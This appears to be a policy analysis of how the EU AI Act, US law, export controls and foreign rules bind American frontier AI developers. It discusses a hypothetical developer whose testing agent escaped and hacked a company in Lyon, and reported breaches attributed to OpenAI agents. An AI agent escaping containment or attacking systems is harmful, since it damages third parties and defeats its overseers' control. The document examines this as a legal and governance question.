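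If Bayline's duties began in February, the Commission could fine it for testing the agent without first considering whether it might escape. If they began only with the escape, careless preparation would not have broken the Act, and Bayline would only have to do what the Act requires afterwards, such as reporting the incident and reducing the remaining risk.

#### Duties from the start of training

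The first position matches the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, under which a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training. The Act itself also supports it, since Article 55 covers risks from a model's development and Article 52 can require notice before training starts. Neither rule would make much sense if the Act imposed no duties before release.

A developer's lawyers could reply that early notification is a narrow exception and that "development" in Article 55 means work a company does on a model after releasing it. This argument is possible but strained, because most of the development that creates a model's dangerous abilities happens before release. The guidelines carry less weight than the Act because they only state the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice can disagree.

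However, this reading only explains when duties begin for a model that the company sells in Europe or plans to sell there. If a company never intends to release a model, the Act's main condition for covering the company, placing a model on the EU market, is not met. OpenAI may have this defence for the Hugging Face incident because, according to The Next Web, it said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released.

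The Commission has a possible answer, because its guidelines treat later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. If OpenAI developed the research model from the same training run as a product on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the two were one model, already on the market. That argument would fail if the research model came from a separate run. Soares also reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent. If the other was on sale in Europe at the time, Article 2's exclusion for work before release would not cover it.

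#### Duties from the moment of escape

No article of the Act brings an excluded test into scope because it caused an accident, and Bayline had not supplied its model to the company its agent attacked. The official's position is still easy to defend as policy, since a company in Lyon suffers the same damage whether or not the model that broke into its network is on sale.

The exclusion's exception for "testing in real world conditions" would probably not help the Commission. A court would probably limit the exception to trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and Bayline meant to keep its agent inside. The Commission could instead rely on its view that purely internal use can count if it affects the rights of people in the EU. It would then have to show that a test is "use" in this sense and that the incident affected people in the EU. The official treated the effect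 on the EU market as established for Hugging Face, an American platform. But Bloomberg's sources say the Commission was still asking in October whether the breaches had affected EU organisations.

Those sources also describe a narrower approach, which treats the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would accuse Bayline of planning its tests badly and cite the break-in in Lyon as evidence, without having to prove that the escape itself made the Act apply. This approach depends on duties that begin during training, so it works well for a model that Bayline plans to sell in Europe and poorly for one it will never release.

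| Model under test | Lawyers who exclude testing | Duties from the start of training | Duties from the moment of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on sale in the EU | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Unreleased version from the same training run as a model on sale | Probably not covered | Covered, as the same model | Covered only after an escape that affects the EU market |
| New model planned for release in the EU | Not covered | Covered | Covered only after an escape that affects the EU market |
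| Internal model the company will never release | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered only after an escape that affects the EU market |

The Act's text favours the Commission's life-cycle reading for models on their way to the European market, but the lawyers' reading for internal models. Only the official's version would cover a harmful escape by an internal model. The Commission may have an easier case against one company than the other, depending on which models took part, which it could learn from the companies' answers.

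Both companies could also argue that the Commission cannot punish the July hacks or OpenAI's two earlier incidents, because they took place before 2 August 2026, when the article on fines began to apply. The Commission could reply that the duties had bound the companies since August 2025, or focus on failures that continued after the power to fine began, such as a report that a company still had not filed. A misleading answer to the October requests would be easier to punish than the hacks, because it would have happened after August and is a separate ground for a fine whether or not the Act covers testing.

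### The plan for formal proceedings

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. Its sources were people familiar with the matter, whom it did not name because the information was confidential. KultureGeek's article cites Bloomberg, so it does not confirm the story independently. On the record, a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. Press reports that the EU was already "investigating" the two companies in October therefore describe preliminary inquiries.

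Under the Commission's July regulation on procedure, officials may demand documents and test models before opening proceedings. Opening them would show that the Commission was considering a fine. It would also make the case harder to drop quietly, because the Commission can let an informal inquiry lapse but must adopt a decision to close formal proceedings. If it sent a company preliminary findings instead of closing the case, the company would have at least 21 days to reply. The regulation's articles on opening and closing a case set no deadline for the Commission to reach a decision, so even proceedings opened in December might not lead to a fine for a long time.

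The regulation also lets the Commission act before it opens a case. If a risk of serious damage makes the matter urgent, it may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so the dispute over testing would arise here too. A company might also argue that a regulation on procedure cannot create such a strong power. The Commission has not announced any such order.

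Officials have reasons to hesitate. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to Soares. The AI Office is also small. The New Indian Express put its staff at about 125 in October, and Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Benifei thinks that is far too few. The Commission also depends on access to the models. The New Indian Express reports that after US export control orders, the EU had to wait months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

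By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines, orders or formal findings that a developer had broken its duties. The closest it had come was to acknowledge that OpenAI had filed no report on the RubyGems incident.

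## Whether EU rules shape the models Americans use

Even if the Commission opened and won cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, it could order changes only to what the companies offer in Europe. Premise 4, that EU duties in practice also govern the versions Americans use at home, therefore depends on the companies' choices.

### Companies that adopt EU rules and governments that copy them

Scholars call the Brussels effect de facto when companies apply EU rules everywhere, and de jure when other governments copy those rules into law. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, companies adopt the rules because of the size of Europe's consumer market, and governments copy them because of the EU's reputation as a regulator.

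Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, counts the direct legal reach of EU law, the subject of premise 3, as a separate effect.

Premise 4 can be true only if companies adopt the EU's duties for the models Americans use. If Congress copied those duties, federal rules would replace the state ones and premise 2 would be false. Preemption would stop states from copying them. If Brazil or Japan copied them, Americans would gain nothing directly, and the EU would no longer be the only binding regulator.

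Other governments have copied little of the EU's AI rules so far. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) read the primary legal texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. They found none outside the EU that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. According to *Burying the Brussels Effect*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis, only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and both efforts had stalled.

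The resemblance between American state laws and the EU's Code of Practice is weak evidence that state lawmakers borrowed from Europe. The Washington think tank CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that "mirror industrial practice". Companies were publishing safety frameworks before either the Code or SB 53 existed, so EU officials and California legislators may both have copied the companies.

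### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's theory is that companies extend EU rules beyond the EU when five conditions hold. The EU's market must be large, and its regulators must be able to write and enforce good rules. The rules must be strict, and they must protect consumers, who, unlike factories, cannot be moved abroad to avoid them. Splitting the product by region must also cost companies too much. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adapted these conditions to AI while the AI Act was still a proposal.

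The condition on market size holds. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% came out later in the EU than in the US or never came out in the EU. In the first five months of 2026, the companies delayed or withheld no publicly released model in the EU, though they offered a few specialised models only to selected customers. The data end before the Commission could fine companies under the EU's rules for AI models.

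The EU's regulatory capacity is more doubtful. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's skill at writing regulation to help its AI rules spread. Patrick Van Eecke, a Brussels lawyer who advises companies on the finished Act, called it "a messy piece of legislation" in Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). The AI Office is small and has yet to impose a fine. A company that doubts the Commission will enforce a duty in Europe has little reason to follow it in America.

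An EU rule can raise American standards only where it is stricter than American law. The EU's rules are already broader than any state law, and preemption would widen that gap. EU rules would then have more room to raise American standards, but companies would also save more by following weaker practices in the US. While SB 53 is in force, OpenAI needs a safety framework for its American models anyway, so it would save little by dropping its European practices in the US. If a court struck SB 53 down, OpenAI could save more. Premise 2 therefore makes premise 4 somewhat harder to satisfy.

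A strong federal law could lead companies to apply American rules in Europe. The FRONTIER Act, with its licensed assessors and emergency orders, would be stricter than the EU's rules in some respects. Siegmann and Anderljung thought such a "Washington Effect" unlikely because they did not expect the US to legislate more strictly than the EU.

The condition on consumers is the most clearly met. If Bayline, the invented San Francisco developer, moved its headquarters to Singapore, its customers would still be in Lyon and its EU duties would not change. Siegmann and Anderljung add that customers must keep buying when compliance raises prices or lowers quality, since otherwise the European market shrinks and matters less to companies. Europeans have few ways to switch to a frontier model free of these duties, because every developer that sells one in the EU has to meet them.

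### What a company can split by region

The dispute over premise 4 is mostly about the last condition. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for changing a fundamental feature early in a product's development, which may force the company to maintain two versions in parallel. Splitting a model during its main training run would be extremely expensive, while showing different notices on a website costs almost nothing.

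| Part of the work | What a separate American version would involve | Would Americans get the European standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | A second run at full cost | Almost certainly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | No saving, since the tests describe the same model | Very probably |
| Security of model weights | Weaker protection for copies just as useful to a thief | Very probably |
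| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Some further training, cheap beside the main run | Probably |
| Filters and monitoring of use | Different settings by country | If the company chooses |
| Release date | An earlier American launch | If the company chooses |
| Reports and notices | Fewer documents for Americans | Only those the company publishes |

The effect of EU rules on the models Americans use depends largely on whether a company pays for a measure once per model or again for every user. Suppose Bayline pays outside evaluators €3 million to test its model before the European release. It would pay the same if it also sold the model in America, so it would save nothing by ignoring the results there.

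Filters that block weapons requests run on every query. Suppose running the model costs Bayline €100 million a year for European customers and €500 million for American ones, and the filters add 1%, or €1 million in Europe and €5 million in the US. If maintaining an unfiltered version for Americans cost €2 million a year, Bayline would save €3 million a year by offering one. It would probably keep the filters anyway, because a single attack by an American customer could cost it far more in lawsuits and lost business. But it might well drop an expensive safeguard against a milder harm.

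Schwab and colleagues present both sides of the academic debate. They credit Christoph with the view that companies can split AI compliance by region more easily than they could split data protection. To comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), firms rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the rules may eventually require changes to the model itself.

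Iradukunda, by contrast, argues that the Code's safety measures all apply to the model and not to the products built on it, so companies would find it too costly to customise models for each market and the Code would become the worldwide baseline for its signatories. This is convincing for training and testing but goes too far for the Code as a whole. Harmful manipulation is one of the four dangers that every signatory must assess, and OpenAI thinks the best way to address it may be through measures such as monitoring after release, which a company can vary by country.

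Christoph is right about paperwork, but a company that has tested its model for Europe also knows the results when it sells the model in America. If Bayline's tests showed that its model could help a novice make a nerve agent, and Bayline sold the model in Ohio without safeguards, its report to the AI Office could become evidence against it in an American lawsuit.

Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that a compliance team preparing its first model report under the Code can tailor it to Europe alone or write it so that regulators elsewhere could also understand and accept it. Preemption would remove one reason for the second option, because no state regulator would be left to read the report.

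If a signatory launches a model in the EU and the US on the same day, it must finish the European risk assessment before any American uses the model. The companies in GovAI's study brought 89% of their releases to the EU no later than to the US. A signatory could launch in the US first, but it would then have to manage two launches and keep European customers waiting.

Article 55 also gives the Commission some grounds for looking beyond Europe. A company that protected only its European servers would probably break the article's cybersecurity rule, because thieves could use weights copied from a data centre in Texas just as easily as weights copied in Dublin. The article covers the sources of systemic risk too, and the Commission could argue that an unfiltered American version of a model is such a source if someone in Ohio could use it to attack a hospital in Lyon. A company would reply that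 the Commission has no authority over sales in Ohio, and no case has tested the argument.

### What the academic studies found

Siegmann and Anderljung applied their conditions to each part of the Commission's 2021 proposal and compared it with earlier EU rules on data protection, product liability and product safety. They tentatively concluded that companies and governments would adopt parts of the Act. Among companies, they expected the strongest effect on large American technology firms with "high-risk" systems. Such systems were then estimated to make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

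The proposal had no special duties for general-purpose models, so the study claimed only that these models "may also experience" the effect. Its reason was that developers might want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules, so nobody can check the study's most confident prediction before December 2027.

Later authors expected less of the EU's rules. AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026) summarises several of them. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution predicted uneven effects across industries and only minor changes in behaviour from the transparency rules. Czerniawski studied the GDPR's enforcement record and found that EU countries have persistently struggled to enforce it abroad. Almada and Radu were concerned that a law modelled on product safety might spread weaker protections than the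 EU's policy goals require. These authors reasoned mostly from the Act's text and the history of other EU laws.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that model providers still use the GDPR's terminology in their privacy policies, while the EU AI Act has left "only faint traces". Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly refers to the Act, in a supplementary document.

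*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, and found that explicit references to the AI Act were rare. Some publishers claimed to comply, some passed the responsibility to whoever uses their model, and some said the Act did not apply because theirs was not a general-purpose model. Their statements dealt more with who is responsible than with how anyone complies.

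These results are evidence against a broad Brussels effect, but they are weak evidence about frontier developers. A company would not describe its tests for weapons risks in a privacy policy, and it can follow a law without naming it. Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell also cannot be downloaded from Hugging Face. Frontier developers' safety frameworks are better evidence.

### One framework for California and Brussels

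OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is both its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework the Code requires it to have.

OpenAI's list of dangers includes harmful manipulation, which comes from the EU's Code, and murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting on its own, which come from California's SB 53. OpenAI also measures severe harm partly by American-style thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model sold in both Europe and the United States goes through one assessment that covers all of this.

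OpenAI does less to assess harmful manipulation, which only the EU requires it to assess, than other risks. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is still in the "early stages" of developing a method for manipulation. That may be because manipulation is hard to measure, but so far the EU requirement has changed OpenAI's list of risks more than its testing.

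The document also divides OpenAI's duties by region. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI promises to update its report on a model when the reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, but only for models subject to the EU Act. Americans would benefit from that update if OpenAI sold the same model in the EU and the US, but the document contains no such promise for models sold only in the US.

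Other developers could write a combined document without much difficulty. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a free template for an imaginary company, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presented as a response to SB 53. If SB 53 were preempted, California law would no longer require Anthropic to publish the framework, but the company would still need one for the AI Office.

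### Whether practice changed after August 2025

EU rules did not prompt companies to start publishing these frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began doing so voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one. By December 2025, twelve companies had. When the Commission published the Code, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that it would push frontier companies towards safer practices, but the evidence since then is mixed.

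The best evidence for a change comes from *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions. The timing suggests that regulation had an effect, but not which law was responsible, because SB 53 took effect five months after the EU duties and seven months before the Commission could enforce them.

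Four months after the EU duties began, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave a less encouraging picture. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, 34%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The paper also found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without a clear justification. The scores compare written promises with a demanding ideal, so they don't measure what companies do in practice or whether they comply with the Code.

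Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute has urged the company to reverse changes in that revision of its policy. Anthropic remains a signatory of the European Code, which still commits it not to go ahead with a model until it judges the risk acceptable, although Anthropic decides what counts as acceptable.

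### Whom the EU duties protect

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a risk is systemic if it significantly affects the "Union market", whether through a model's reach or through harm to things like public health, security and fundamental rights. The limit to the EU market matters little for a danger such as a pandemic, which would also spread to the United States.

Other dangers are tied to a place. Suppose Bayline has to assess whether its model could manipulate voters. It could satisfy the AI Office with tests in French, German and Polish about European elections and never examine an American campaign. It could also test the model's ability to attack the control systems of European water companies and skip equipment found only in the US. Many of a model's abilities carry over between countries, so Bayline might learn a good deal about American risks from these tests, but EU law would not require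 it to look for them.

Americans would also have trouble finding out what the EU knows. If SB 53 were preempted and not replaced, no American law written for frontier developers would require Bayline to tell a US authority or the public that intruders had copied its weights. Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with it. The obvious American recipient would be CAISI, which has no power to make Bayline act on a warning.

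EU rules protect Americans least reliably when the company and the Commission disagree. If the Commission objected to a risk and Bayline retrained the model, Americans would probably get the safer version, but if Bayline only turned on a filter for European users, Americans would keep the unfiltered version.

### How far EU rules reach into the American market

EU rules probably set a minimum for how frontier developers test and secure models they sell in both Europe and the US, because a separate, weaker process for the US would save them little. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that EU rules govern the models Americans use. The minimum would matter more if state laws were preempted, since companies would have fewer other legal reasons to meet it.

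Premise 4 fails for the parts of a service that companies can easily vary by country. Developers could launch earlier in the US, loosen filters there and tell American authorities nothing about an incident without clearly breaking EU law. They could also keep a model out of Europe, in which case even the EU's minimum requirements would probably not apply to it. Americans would benefit from much of the safety testing done for the EU, but only while companies found it convenient to share those benefits.

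## Whether Brussels would be the only binding regulator

If Congress or a court removed the state frontier laws, American developers would still answer to judges, state attorneys general, federal agencies and some foreign governments. Premise 5, that no other body binds these companies, is therefore false if it refers to all law, though it is much closer to true if it refers only to rules written for frontier safety.

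A rule is binding if a company risks a legal penalty by abandoning it. This requires a legal duty, a body able to enforce it, and no right for the company to drop it at will. Leaving the place where a law applies doesn't count as dropping it at will, since a company can escape most laws that way. Bayline, for example, could end its EU duties only by giving up its European customers, so the EU rules are binding. A testing agreement that Bayline could end tomorrow without losing a customer is not binding.

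### Lawsuits after a harm

Suppose a customer uses Bayline's model to make a nerve agent and kills people with it in Ohio. The victims' families could sue Bayline for negligence under state common law, which judges develop case by case. They would have to show that Bayline owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused the deaths. They could also bring a product liability claim, arguing that the model had a defective design or inadequate warnings.

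Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case. The Ohio families would also have to deal with the killer's own responsibility, since a court might not blame Bayline for a crime it could not have foreseen. But Bayline would have difficulty arguing that the crime was unforeseeable, because its own framework names nerve agents as a danger.

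Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a preemption proposal by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, relies heavily on such suits. Ball notes that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, has not traditionally protected AI systems in the same way. He argues that people who call for new AI "accountability" laws overlook the accountability that courts already provide. His plan would keep common law and bar several kinds of state AI law for three years. It would also require frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce serious risks, so even Ball does not leave catastrophic risk to the courts alone.

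One reason not to do so is that a company can't pay more in damages than it has. If an attack killed 1,000 people and courts awarded €10 million for each death, Bayline would owe €10 billion, five times its annual turnover. It would go bankrupt long before paying that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster of that size. A lawsuit also comes too late for the victims, although the fear of one can make a company more careful beforehand.

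### Consumer protection and securities law

State consumer-protection laws and the Federal Trade Commission Act forbid companies to deceive their customers. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI tools to hospitals, over its claims about the tools' accuracy. If Bayline advertised that outside experts had tested its model for weapons risks when they had not, an attorney general could sue on the same theory.

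This duty is binding, but it requires only honesty. If Bayline withdrew its safety framework, announced that it had done so and made no further promises, an attorney general would have little basis for a case under the deception rules. The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Releasing a dangerous model without tests might qualify. However, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first unfair practice, and the commission that would have to bring this untried case has itself proposed a theory for preempting state AI laws.

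Securities law works in much the same way, but protects investors rather than customers. Public companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft must disclose material risks, and the federal rule against securities fraud also covers private companies that sell shares. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. A developer that lied to investors about its safety tests would run the same legal risk on a larger scale. But the law covers only information that matters to a reasonable investor, and a danger to the public may not matter much to investors if the company is unlikely to pay for the harm.

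### What the savings clauses would keep

The main preemption proposals would leave most of this general law in place, but on different terms.

The House's 2025 moratorium exempted general laws, so it would have allowed ordinary negligence suits. The exceptions in a late Senate compromise included common law and consumer protection law, but only where they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A developer could have raised that condition as a defence in almost any suit.

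The Great American AI Act draft also exempts general laws from preemption. Its other savings clause, which Out of Control relies on, protects state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model. That clause would not help a company attacked by an AI agent during a test, because the model would not yet have been deployed. The company would need the exemption for general laws, which should cover a negligence suit.

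According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act would keep general law, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors and states' own purchasing rules. Under the bill's text, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), however, the licensed assessors that review the largest developers would be immune from suits over catastrophic harm from a model they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An assessor that had followed the federal rules could not, as a matter of law, be guilty of such misconduct. The immunity does not extend to developers, though a developer could cite a favourable assessment as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

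The White House's March framework poses the greatest threat to lawsuits. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that it would stop states from penalising developers when third parties use their models unlawfully, as in the Ohio attack. A damages award to a victim's family may not be a "penalty", and the framework also asks Congress to spare general laws, so Congress would have to specify which principle prevails. If Congress favoured developers, Americans would lose the state frontier laws and much of the common law that might otherwise make up for their loss.

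### Federal arrangements without legal force

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute CAISI. Developers sign such agreements voluntarily, and CAISI cannot stop a release because of what it finds.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a similar arrangement for models with dangerous cyber abilities. According to *Free to Build* (2026), the order asks developers to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before wider release and places no binding limits on how they build them. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. In May Trump had scrapped a version on the day he was due to sign it, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to CIO Dive. Companies have little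 reason to plan around a policy that a president can drop and revive within weeks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document, which calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside evaluator, and a board committee to review the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

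The wording is weak even for a voluntary promise. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with the agreements that CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, negotiates with companies. Those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, though they use "will" when they promise to hold regular meetings on standards. This phrasing also weakens the one legal route that might have given the accord some force, because a company that said only that it believed in outside audits has not deceived customers by failing to get one.

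Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that the president's new Super Intelligence Force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. The report will not bind any company either.

### How the administration held back two releases

The government's actions in June 2026 were far more forceful than any of these documents, and they are the best evidence against the claim that only Brussels would have power over American developers.

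The Commerce Department's export order of 12 June covered Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

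#### The legal authority for the order

Commerce cited two powers for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let it tell a particular company by letter that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Commerce has often sent such letters about semiconductors bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the method as ordinary and the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

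The main legal question is whether using a chatbot counts as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable users see the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

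Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail, because the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to foreigners in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

Another weakness is that the military-intelligence rule names particular countries, among them Russia and China, but the order also covered people from countries such as Canada. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew it a week later, which may leave the court nothing to decide.

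Congress also seems to doubt that Commerce can already regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown points to a pending bill that would grant this power, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had it. The House has passed such a bill, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The same article describes a rule of 16 November that requires overseas data centres serving customers in countries such as China and Russia to identify who uses their American chips. That rule is binding, but it concerns who may use the chips and does not govern how American developers test their models.

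While the June order lasted, it met every part of the test for "binding", because Anthropic had a legal duty that Commerce could enforce and the company could not opt out of. But the order covered only one company's models and set no standard that other developers could follow. Commerce could also reimpose it quickly. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

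#### The request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the Anthropic order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a CNN report carried by Hiru News.

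OpenAI agreed to the request and released the model to a small group on 26 June. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, relays an Axios report that the White House then cleared a general launch after technical tests and talks with the company. OpenAI planned that launch for 9 July, so the request delayed it by about two weeks.

Officials do not appear to have cited any law that required OpenAI to wait. The June executive order disclaims any intent to create a "licensing regime", and OpenAI's executives said at the time that the order's voluntary process did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. But OpenAI had Anthropic's example to consider. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites sources who say the government had told Anthropic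 that Fable would be the first test of the new order. Officials believed that Anthropic could have avoided the export controls by engaging more deeply with them. A developer that heard this would have good reason to treat the next request as mandatory.

Accounts differ on how far the practice has gone since then. In July, CNBC's sources said the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, while a White House official denied that it approves releases (ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

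The request to OpenAI therefore changed a release although no binding rule required it, and the order to Anthropic was binding but rested on doubtful authority. Neither told developers in advance what they must do to launch a model. Anthropic complained about this and asked Congress for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to the Miami Herald. The FRONTIER Act would partly address that complaint by making its emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026)).

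### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China's main rules on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. These duties are strict, but they mostly concern political and other forbidden content. A separate government framework discusses dangers such as loss of control, but it is not binding.

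The Chinese rules hardly affect American frontier developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. If a Chinese company builds a public chatbot on a model whose weights Meta has published, the duties fall on the Chinese company.

South Korea is the real exception to premise 5. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea. Article 32 requires developers of AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in the American state laws. It also adds conditions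 about how advanced and risky the system is, which give the ministry some room to decide that an American model falls outside the article.

If Bayline sold its model in Seoul and the ministry found that it met those conditions, Bayline would have a legal duty written for the most powerful AI, and a Korean minister could order the company to correct a breach. The Act as passed caps the fine for ignoring such an order at 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be about 60,000 times as large. The Korean Act also leaves much more to the company than EU law does. This fits Schwab and colleagues' finding on evaluation duties, because a company can assess risks without running the kind of tests that the EU demands.

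The United Kingdom has no statute for frontier developers. Its AI Security Institute tests American models before release, but only by agreement with the companies. The Online Safety Act does bind American firms with British users and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. In January 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Act into the social network X over sexualised images people had made with its chatbot, Grok. The Act deals with illegal and harmful content, so a developer could comply with it fully without testing whether its model can help someone attack a power grid.

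### How far "only" has to be narrowed

| Source of the constraint | Binding on American frontier developers? | Written for frontier safety? | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence and product liability | Yes | No | After someone suffers harm |
| Consumer protection and securities law | Yes | No | Mostly after a company misleads people |
| Export controls | Yes | No | At the government's discretion |
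| CAISI agreements, June order, September accord | No | Yes | Before release, if the company cooperates |
| White House requests to delay a model | No | Partly | Before release |
| China's generative AI rules | Only if they serve the Chinese public | No | Before a launch in China |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, for systems that meet its conditions | Yes | Throughout the system's life |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes, for services it covers | No | While the service operates |
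| EU AI Act | Yes, for models offered in Europe | Yes | Before and after release |

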